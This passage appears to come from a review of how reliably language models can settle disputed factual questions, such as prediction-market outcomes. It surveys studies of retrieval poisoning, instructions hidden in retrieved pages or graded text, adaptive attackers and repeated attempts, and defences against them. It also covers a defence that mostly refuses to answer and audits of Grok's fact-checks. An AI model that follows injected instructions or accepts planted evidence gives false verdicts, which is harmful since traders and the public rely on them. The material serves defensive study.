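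A single false document can do far more harm if it comes first in the search results. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, and let models search them freely. In half of the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first page of results. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5 and from 48.4% to 16.7% for OpenAI's o3. The true articles were still available, but GPT-5 barely searched more, making an average of 6.6 tool calls instead of 6.5. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, though this was a small group working in one of the webs.

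The models' prior knowledge may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although the studies also used different models and scored them differently. One of Mohanty and colleagues' questions is which ocean the Titanic sank in, and a model can reject a false answer to that from memory. It can't do that for an invented world or last week's news, so disputes about recent events are closer to Shah and Ozgur's test.

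### Splitting a claim into parts

Some fact-checking systems break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, attacked two such systems (InFact and DEFAME) and a simple system that searches for the whole claim at once. The attacks targeted AVeriTeC claims that each system had already judged correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

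The researchers planted either generic text about the claim or text targeted at this kind of system. Each claim came with an average of 823 honest items. The table shows the attack success rate when the attacker added 8% as many planted items, or about 66 per claim.

| System | Generic text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| InFact | 45.3% | 59.9% |
| DEFAME | 42.4% | 63.6% |

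Splitting the claim lowered the success of generic text by 12 to 15 points, but targeted text reversed most of that reduction. When just 1% of the evidence was planted, about eight items, targeted text changed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts and 42.4% of DEFAME's. All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer systems may do better.

He and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to narrower search questions, which are less likely to bring up generic text. That fits InFact, where generic planted text made up 63% of the retrieved evidence, compared with 88% in the simple system. It does not fit DEFAME, where the share was 84%. DEFAME's resistance must come mainly from something else, perhaps from checking partial answers against one another.

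SAFE also splits claims, but it did badly in Wang and colleagues' test. Every method in that test received the same three documents, so splitting the claim could not change what the model read.

### Published reasons help attackers and objectors

InFact and DEFAME publish a justification with each verdict. He and colleagues let their attacker submit the claim and read the justification before planting anything, and the attack used what it learned in two ways. When they removed one of these uses, success against InFact with 1% planted fell 12.4 points, from 46.0% to 33.6%, the largest drop they reported. Removing the other lowered it by 2.6 points. With 8% planted, the drops were 3.0 and 6.6 points, respectively. They removed only one use at a time, so the results do not show how much the success rate would fall if a system published no justification.

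They call this a trade-off between transparency and security. An adjudicator has strong reason to be transparent, because people who might object to a verdict need to see what it is based on. UMA gives them two hours to object. A trader can look into three unfamiliar websites in that time if the verdict lists them as its sources, but has to repeat the whole investigation if the verdict is only "Yes".

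Keeping the justifications secret would also give limited protection. The attack still succeeded a third of the time when it didn't use them in the way that helped it most. And an attacker can often get a system's reasoning before the official verdict. If a market names its model in advance, as a16z crypto proposes, anyone can ask that model the same question and read the answer.

Controlling the timing looks more promising. An operator could save the retrieved documents before publishing the verdict and its reasons, then have a person check any new evidence that arrives during the challenge period. Traders could still inspect the reasons, but documents planted in response would not automatically count. Attackers could still practice on the model beforehand, so it would also help to keep the exact search queries private until the documents were saved. He and colleagues did not test any such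 arrangement.

### Filtering out suspect documents

Most filters look for documents that stand out from the others, and they can fail when planted text is fluent. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested a filter whose developers had reported 94% detection. It caught only 27 to 38% of their planted sentences. Their own filter, GLAD, caught 70 to 86% and had almost no effect on accuracy when there was no attack. On a dataset with six truth labels, it recovered 73 to 80% of the performance lost to the attack.

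However, Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences only in the evidence used to train a small classifier, which then judged new claims on clean evidence. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about corrupting a fact-checker's training than about deceiving a language model while it is judging claims. The researchers also did not test GLAD against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Mohanty and colleagues tested their own defence, which screens documents, ranks them by trust and then takes a vote among three models. It appeared to work extremely well against the original PoisonedRAG documents. But when they altered the documents to get past the first screen, all 500 passed it.

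| Question set | Documents | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The first screen had provided nearly all the protection, and the other two layers gave none without it. On Natural Questions, the defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one. Mohanty and colleagues attribute this to the later layers discarding honest documents. But when the researchers controlled the number of false documents, the layers discarded honest ones mostly when there were few or no false ones, so the cause of the extra six points remains unclear.

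Filters that look for outliers also have trouble when most of the documents are false. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a detector that makes the system abstain when the search scores look suspicious. The detector stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five, because the system read only five passages in total.

Their results also depend on how the replies are scored. TrustRAG, a filter with an extra step for resolving conflicts, cut the number of replies that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35 to 11 out of 100, as judged by another model. The number that contained the answer was 60 with or without TrustRAG, but many of the replies given with TrustRAG mentioned the answer only to question or reject it.

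Warning the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made results worse on that second measure, raising endorsements from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong's main model was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so stronger models might respond differently. An operator should still test such a warning before relying on it.

Filtering helped against targeted text but left a large risk. He et al. tested a filter that removes tightly clustered documents. When 1% of the documents were planted, the filter lowered attack success from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact and from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME. Rewording the claim before checking it was less effective and left success at 39.4% on both systems.

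### Checking whether sources are independent

An attacker can also make one false report look like several. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, supported by either one report or three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with the reprints, while phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report.

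Adding a note that the three reports were reprints of a single story made no significant difference for Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false. It apparently treated the note as a warning, when it should have counted the three reports as one.

Removing copied reports before the model read them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles, used software to group reports that copied one another, and showed the model only one report from each group.

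| Planted reports | False claims phi4 accepted | False claims Llama 3.2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No copies removed | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| Plain copies, one shown per group | 9% | 7% |
| Reworded copies, one shown per group | 14% | 9% |
| Copies disguised as independent reports, one shown per group | 34% | 25% |

The defence reduced acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. It needed two detectors because the first, which compares only wording, linked none of the reworded copies to their originals. The second checks whether a later report adds new names and figures, and an attacker who disguises the copies can partly defeat it.

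Honest reporters who rework a press release or an agency story usually add details of their own, and the second detector recognized only 17% of such reports as sharing a source. In the earlier bridge example, the detector would probably treat a newspaper story based on the bus company's statement as independent, and counting it separately would change the verdict from "No" to "Yes".

A copy detector cannot catch two sources that privately agree to tell the same lie. In a simulation, phi4 accepted 60% of such claims, and removing copies made no difference because there were none. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) adds that a record of where each report came from will miss hidden common causes, and that an attacker can also fake the original sources unless something restricts who can create them.

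### Limiting the weight of any one source

A different approach limits the damage from false documents that get through. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divided the retrieved passages into small groups, had the model answer from each group separately, and then combined the answers. A false passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

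They could also prove a minimum level of accuracy. On one set of news questions, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, they proved that the answer would stay correct whatever a small, fixed number of planted passages contained, even if the attacker knew everything about the defence. The other 62% had no such guarantee. The proof is stronger evidence than a low success rate against one particular attack, because an attacker can't get around it by adapting to the defence.

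Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that this method loses information when it combines answers. Their system also uses search rankings. It gets an answer from each document, finds which answers contradict one another, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are consistent. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. Their main guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the software rarely misjudges whether answers contradict one another.

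Both methods depend on honest evidence outnumbering false evidence. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even people could not answer correctly from the documents alone. That requirement is reasonable for general-knowledge questions, but in a dispute, false evidence can outnumber honest evidence even without an attacker. On the night of the Venezuelan vote, a system that kept the largest group of documents that agreed with each other would probably have kept the stories that relayed the official result and dropped the first reports of the tally sheets.

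### Abstaining when the evidence looks bad

A system can also defend itself by declining to answer, but attack success rates overstate how well this works. Researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so attacks on a system that refuses every question have a success rate of zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) compared two defences for a system that answers questions about construction regulations.

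| Defence | Attack success rate | Questions answered under attack | Answered correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on retrieved documents | 2.3% | 100% | 85.7% |
| All defences together | 0.0% | 20% | 16.7% |

The combination looks better if only attack success is measured, but the filter gives about five times as many correct answers. The layer that caused most of the refusals also lowered accuracy by 58 to 74 points when there was no attack. Evaluations should therefore report a defence's coverage alongside its success rate.

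An attacker may also want the model to refuse to answer. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that planted text can make a model refuse even when it also has documents containing the answer. In a market that pays out "No" or splits the money when nobody can establish the result, a trader could profit from the refusal. Escalating the case to people avoids this if they look for evidence themselves rather than only reading the documents the system found.

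### Getting a planted document found

Most of these success rates don't account for how hard it is for an outsider to get a false page into the results of a real search engine. Wang and colleagues put the false documents directly in front of the model, and Shah and Ozgur assigned theirs the top search position. He and colleagues made the system find the planted text, but in a prepared store of several hundred items. Shen and colleagues point out that search companies have spent more than two decades making their rankings hard to manipulate.

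The chance of success against a live system is therefore a product:

overall success = chance that the system finds the planted document × chance of success once it does

The search may return planted documents for only a small share of questions. *RAGuard* (2026) used 1,000 questions and calculated attack success only for those where the search returned a planted document. At 10% poisoning, that was 69 questions, so the attack could have succeeded on at most 6.9% of all questions. At 30% poisoning, it was 190 questions, so the maximum was 19%.

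An attacker with a bet on one market can choose a question with few honest pages about it, and does not need a high average over 1,000 questions. When there are few honest pages, a planted page is easier to find and makes up more of what the model reads. The laboratory figures probably greatly overstate the danger from an outsider for a presidential election, because established outlets publish thousands of reports on it. They may overstate it much less for a market on whether a small town has been captured.

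If a rule names an agency's website or an online map as the resolution source, the adjudicator goes straight to that page, so an attacker who can edit it does not have to compete for a place in the search results. Filters that compare documents with one another would be little help if the system had to rely on that page alone.

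## Experiments with instructions hidden in cited documents

A planted document can contain a command as well as a false claim. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker supplies false evidence for a verdict, such as an invented report that a bridge has reopened. In prompt injection, the attacker instructs the model to give a particular verdict, and the text need not mention the bridge.

Injection is possible because an adjudicator's software joins the operator's instructions, the question, the resolution rule and the retrieved documents into one sequence of text, and the model processes all of it in the same way. Developers mark where each document begins and ends, and they train models to obey the operator instead of the documents. Trained models usually do so, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately,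 but today's language models have no separate input for data.

An attacker can type instructions directly into a chat or put them in a web page or file that the model will read later. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first full account of the indirect method. This method is the main danger for a model acting as an adjudicator, because a bettor who can't talk to the model can still publish a page that it may read.

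An adjudicator can't ignore every instruction in its input, because the resolution rule is an instruction, and Polymarket sometimes adds clarifications after trading has begun. Operators can reduce the confusion by supplying the rules and clarifications themselves, so that the system never has to accept them from a search result.

Injection also differs from poisoning in how other evidence affects it. Accurate reports can outweigh a false one, which is why attacks in the poisoning experiments usually grew stronger as the share of false documents rose. An injected command can work even when every other document contradicts the verdict it calls for. But injection is easier to prove, because a false report may be an honest mistake, while there is almost no innocent reason for a local news page to include instructions telling an AI system how to rule.

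### Attacks on models that grade text

Most security research on model judges concerns the grading of text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) examined 863 works and selected 45 for review, eight of which study attacks on a judge. In these studies, the attacker usually writes the text the model grades, as some researchers did when they hid instructions to automated peer reviewers in their manuscripts.

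The success rates are high, though most of the models are old. Maloyan and Namiot found that injections succeeded against open models 50 to 68% of the time on average, and against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 27 to 44% of the time. Shi and colleagues used software to optimise the injected text, which raised success on open models from about 40% for the best handwritten attack to between 89 and 99%. Text they optimised on a small open model also worked on GPT-4 79% of the time, so keeping an adjudicator's model private gives only partial protection.

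An insider can make a judge less reliable without hiding instructions in a document. Ding and colleagues, also covered by the survey, made small changes to the written criteria that a judge applied. The judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it, but its accuracy on a separate set of questions about harmful content fell by up to 27.9%. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better than the originals. In markets such as Gensyn's, the person who creates a question also writes the model's instructions, and the model could still score well on a standard test even if those instructions favored one side in a particular market.

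The broadest experiment, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 models. Each task had a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one, which people had checked. The attacker could change only the poor answer. In one version the judge scored that answer alone, and in the other it chose between the two.

When the judge had to choose, its failure rate depended heavily on the task:

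| What the judge was comparing | How often it failed to choose the good answer |
|---|---|
| Summaries of computer code | 74.0% |
| Summaries of news articles | 69.6% |
| Newly written code | 61.7% |
| Code translated between programming languages | 44.9% |
| Translations between human languages | 35.3% |
| Answers in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge | 28.3–30.9% |

These figures are averages over three attacks and four judges. They include cases that the judge would have got wrong without any attack, so they overstate how many verdicts the attacks changed. A judge that chose at random would fail half the time.

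When models scored single answers, an attack counted as successful if it raised the score at all beyond what a change in the answer's quality would explain. The results look much worse by this measure. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 82.8% of cases, but raised its scores by only about 1.2 points out of ten on average. A shift of that size could alter a close ranking but would rarely turn a clear "No" into a "Yes". The newer and stronger models had no consistent advantage.

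The wording of the judge's own instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Under one attack, the small model Mistral 7B failed 37.5% of the time with a short set of instructions and 96.3% with a longer, widely used set. Li and colleagues then searched for a more robust wording and cut the failure rate to 14.2%. An operator who tests a model with one set of instructions therefore learns little about how well it will resist attack with another.

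Li and colleagues also tested a commercial judging service run by Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks had little effect, but a tailored one greatly raised the scores of a flawed answer. The survey treats this as a weakness of the platform, but Li and colleagues are more cautious in their revised paper because they tested only one answer.

### Does grading tell us about facts?

Of the tasks tested, logic, mathematics and knowledge are the closest to an adjudicator's work, and their results are the most encouraging. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks leave less room for manipulation because they have clearer standards of correctness. Summaries, by contrast, can be better or worse in many ways.

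That advantage may not carry over to a dispute about last week's events. A judge can work out a sum and reject a wrong answer even when the surrounding text tells it to accept that answer. It can't check recent news this way, just as models couldn't check claims about Shah and Ozgur's invented world. Even in mathematics, the failure rate ranged from 6.8% for one small model to 60.0% for another, so the type of question alone doesn't protect a judge.

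An attacker also has less control over what an adjudicator reads. In a grading test, the hostile text always reaches the judge and makes up all or half of what it evaluates. An adjudicator may read ten documents, and the attacker's page has to be among them. In an exploratory test on one small model, Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the number of answers rose, with the sharpest fall between two and three. This result may not carry over to adjudication, because those answers were competing for first place, while a command that a model follows in one document can affect how it treats all the others.

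None of the eight attack studies in the survey tests a judge on a disputed news event. The grading research is good evidence that injected text can override a model's judgment, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen to a system that settles markets.

### Success rates in 2026

The most recent figures come from AI companies' system cards, which report the results of tests on new models. These tests mostly involve agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The tests measure whether a model obeys instructions in material it is only supposed to read, but not whether those instructions lead it to a false verdict.

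Anthropic reports testing Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, in three settings. In two of them, the attacker was a program from the security firm Gray Swan that learns from its failures. The filters in the table inspect what an agent's tools return before the agent acts on it. In the browsing test, another filter also approves the agent's actions.

| Test and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts, no filters | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios breached despite filters |
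|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding with a stronger attacker, 200 | Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen, 200 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web, 10 | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
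| | Opus 5 | 2.1% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The browsing test most resembles an adjudicator's work, and its results are the best when filters are on. It is also the least demanding test, because its attacks came from earlier tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the newer models. Part of the protection also came from the filter that approves actions, which would protect an adjudicator less because a model can give a false verdict without taking any suspicious action.

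In the coding tests, the two attackers differed only in that Gray Swan trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 without filters rose from 2.7% with the first attacker to 90.9% with the second. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because it practised on the same scenarios used to score it. The company argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts increase their chance of being caught. Attackers would know much more about their target under a16z crypto's proposal to lock a named model into each market, because traders would know which model to study.

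Fable 5.1's results also partly reflect another model, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place when Anthropic's safety filters detect possible cybersecurity content. This happened with about 64% of requests in the harder coding test, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, but these were probably the least suspicious ones, given the filtering. An operator that has promised traders a particular model would need to check which model gave the verdict.

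Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, so these figures are one version old. Other companies' results are harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, the kind an adjudicator faces, worked more often. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* rates GPT-5.6 Sol well below Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, and describes OpenAI's next model as more robust than Sol.

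Defenses against hidden instructions have improved. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts breached Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of tests when it was operating a computer screen, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In September, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 2 of 14 scenarios (14%). The gap is large, although the two tests may have used different attackers. The February report also said that no attacks succeeded in coding tests after 200 attempts, but by September a better attacker was breaching newer models in most coding scenarios.

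### Why a low rate per attempt can mislead

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model, from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

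The measured rates are lower because attempts are not independent. Scenarios range from easy to attack to nearly impossible, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a difficult one. Repeated attempts are still effective. In the easier coding test, Fable 5.1 with filters stopped about 98% of attempts, but the attacker got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

Someone trying to influence a market could get extra attempts, for example by publishing more than one page or by targeting many markets and needing only one to pay out. At a success rate of 2% per market, targeting 50 markets would produce one false verdict on average. Rehearsing on a public copy of the model is worse for the defender, because nobody sees the failed attempts.

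An operator can make attacks on the live system much less useful to repeat by sending a case to human reviewers as soon as the system detects an injection. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and an 80% chance of detection, and otherwise has no effect. If the first detection ends the automated process, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%, however many attempts they plan. If the system instead discards the bad page and continues, the chance keeps rising with every attempt. The calculation assumes that the attacker has not already found a text that works by testing in private.

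### Training, filters and separate readers

The simplest defences change the judge's instructions, but they failed in Li and colleagues' experiments. The table shows results for judging translations, where about 60% of attacks succeeded with no defence.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Marking where the submitted text begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
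| Repeating the judge's instructions after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Asking a second model to look for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Breaking the text into unusual fragments | 16.8% | 29.7% |

The defences that stopped attacks also had serious drawbacks. The second model rejected about a third of honest texts, and its results varied widely between languages. An adjudicator that discarded so many honest sources would often miss evidence it needed, though it could send the flagged documents to a person instead. Warnings failed, which fits Dahal and Xiong's finding that telling a model to be careful with unreliable evidence made poisoning worse. Both experiments relied mainly on small models, and companies have since trained newer ones to prioritise the operator's instructions.

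Training can work well against a known weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that judges marked nearly empty answers as correct up to 80 or 90% of the time. They traced this to the judges solving the problem themselves instead of examining the answer they were given. After extra training on empty answers labelled as wrong, the false acceptances almost disappeared. However, attackers can look for other weaknesses, and the researchers showed that software could keep finding new examples of this one.

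Filters produce some of the best published results. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's filters, used together, cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model or filter may stop those attacks but miss new ones. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which showed that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against injection. Mohanty and colleagues' screen against poisoned documents failed in the same way. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who knew which defence they faced, so even the results in the table may be optimistic.

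A language model used as a filter can also be attacked. One study in the survey tested ten models that screen text for harmful content. Superficial changes to the text lowered their detection rates by an average of 12%, but one model's rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

Panels of judges seem more useful against injection than against false evidence. Maloyan and Namiot found that attackers evaded single defences 32 to 67% of the time, while a committee of seven models with different designs cut attack success to between 10 and 19%. The protection depends on the models being different, since attacks transferred between open models 50 to 63% of the time in the same study. But Mohanty and colleagues' three models agreed most when all their documents were false. This is probably because a false report misleads any model that trusts it, while an injection often exploits a weakness that only some models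 have.

A more fundamental defence uses one model to read the documents and another to decide. The first model reads one document at a time and fills in a short form with questions such as "Does this page report that the bridge reopened? On what date? Who is the source?" Software checks that each entry has the right format. The second model receives the operator's instructions, the rule and the completed forms, but never the documents, so an injected command can reach that model only if it fits into a yes-or-no answer, a date or a name.

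This design limits an injected command to roughly the effect of a single false report. The attacker can still make the reader fill in one form wrongly, but can't change how the decider treats the other nine. Xiang and colleagues' defence against poisoning limits damage in a similar way. The design loses detail, because a form may have no place to record that a newspaper got its story from the bus company. It also helps little if the rule names a single resolution source and the injected text is on that page.

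### Solved or contained

Some 2026 results have encouraged the view that injection is nearly solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If later generations also more than halve the rate, injection could become a minor risk compared with bad searches or ambiguous rules.

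The opposing view is that the weakness comes from the way language models work, so better training can make it rarer but can't remove it. In a post on Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, Superalign advises assuming that a patient attacker will eventually get an agent to follow a malicious instruction that looks legitimate. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI advised developers in March 2026 to design systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm, and NIST, the American standards agency, gives the same advice.

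The evidence so far favors containment. Opus 5, the model with no failures in those 129 browser scenarios, failed in all 40 coding scenarios two months later against a better-trained attacker, even with filters on. The settings were different, so the later result does not contradict the earlier one. But it means that a failure rate of zero is specific to the model and attacker tested, and someone with money at stake may be more persistent than that attacker.

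OpenAI also observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than simple commands. If that continues, injection and poisoning will become harder to distinguish, because a model that ignores every command in a document could still accept the document's convincing account of why one source should outweigh another.

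Limiting the damage from a hidden instruction is harder for an adjudicator than for most agents. A company can stop an email assistant from sending money or deleting files and still have a useful assistant. An adjudicator's only important action is its verdict, so its operator has to limit what a false verdict can do, for example by delaying payment, referring large markets to people and leaving time for objections. Objectors also need the exact text the model received, because web pages can contain text that a browser does not display, and someone who opens the cited page may find nothing wrong with it.

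## Audits of systems that answer the public

An audit tests a system that the public already uses. Researchers ask it questions or collect its answers to other people's questions, then score the results. Unlike in the experiments on planted evidence, they don't control which documents the system finds, and they often can't see what it read. An audit can therefore reveal failures in ordinary use without showing what caused them.

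### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Since March 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) have been able to tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under any post and get a public reply. Many ask, "Is this true?" *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a model to classify 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages and found that 17.8% of the requests sought verification.

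Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

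In the newer figures, Grok disagreed with professionals about 42% of the time, but two professionals disagreed with each other almost as often, so 42% can't be taken as Grok's error rate. The figures also don't show that Grok was as good as a professional. With 188 posts, sampling error alone could move Grok's figure by about seven percentage points either way. Grok's disagreements could also be errors, while those between professionals could be differences of emphasis.

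The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both judged, and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. Wack and Warren found much closer agreement when they had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts that Grok had rated. The Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But they counted only posts on which both systems gave a clear answer, so the higher figures leave out the cases that an adjudicator would find hardest.

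Users also choose which bot to ask. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response to it depended on their party.

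Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared them with Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts. Volunteers propose short notes and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. X eventually displayed a note on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in the final sample, typically about seven hours after the first request to Grok. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts it answered about as true and 37.9% as false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, so anyone who wants to dispute them has little to check.

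Their data also allow a rough test of Grok's accuracy. X displayed a note on about 800 of the posts on which Grok had given a clear verdict, and Grok had called about a fifth of those posts true. In more than a third of these apparent conflicts, the note objected to the post's framing or to outdated details, not to its central claim. Grok could rarely have copied the notes, because only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first request. But posts that earn a note are probably unusually clear cases. The comparison also cannot detect accurate posts that Grok called false, because X's rules do not allow it to display notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on these posts.

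### A fake airport video

Breaking news is harder to judge because people ask about events before reporters have established what happened. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, at the start of that conflict. Nearly half concerned misinformation or verification.

An AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins reached 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies confirmed that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

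Someone who asked Grok once would not have seen this inconsistency, but an operator who asked it the same question ten times would probably have received conflicting answers and could have referred the case to people.

Grok relied on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN when it wrongly judged another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, to be real. The reports were evidence that fighting was under way, but not that the video was real. A model settling a market on whether a missile hit a particular building could make the same mistake.

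The Community Note on the airport video helped considerably. Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some later replies still called the video real. In more than 170 replies about another claim, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, Grok always said that it could not verify the claim.

DFRLab chose posts that had spread widely, so the 31% failure rate applies to one fake video, not to Grok's wartime answers in general. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in the 2026 Middle East conflict, where Grok missed some manipulated material but in other cases answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

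### When AI writes the Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which both people and models write notes but only people rate them and decide which ones X should display.

Two studies compared how often X displayed notes by AI programs and by people, and their results point in opposite directions.

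| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Notes on the same set of posts |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes on X over seven months |

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and published 1,614 notes. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because early notes collect more ratings, and X offered it posts only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

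R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts. Its comparison favors the AI writers because they work from posts that users have already flagged, while people write notes on anything, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. The two raw comparisons are therefore weak evidence of who writes better notes. Li and Bakker's adjusted result is better evidence, and the advantage was small.

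A single AI program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller and colleagues built the program and work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. On 30% of the posts with a displayed note, no AI program had proposed one, so the note came from a person.

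All three studies measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. The Community Writer's developers trained it partly on what raters had found helpful. A note approved by people with opposing politics is less likely to be slanted, but those people can still make the same mistake, especially when the note is confidently worded and well written.

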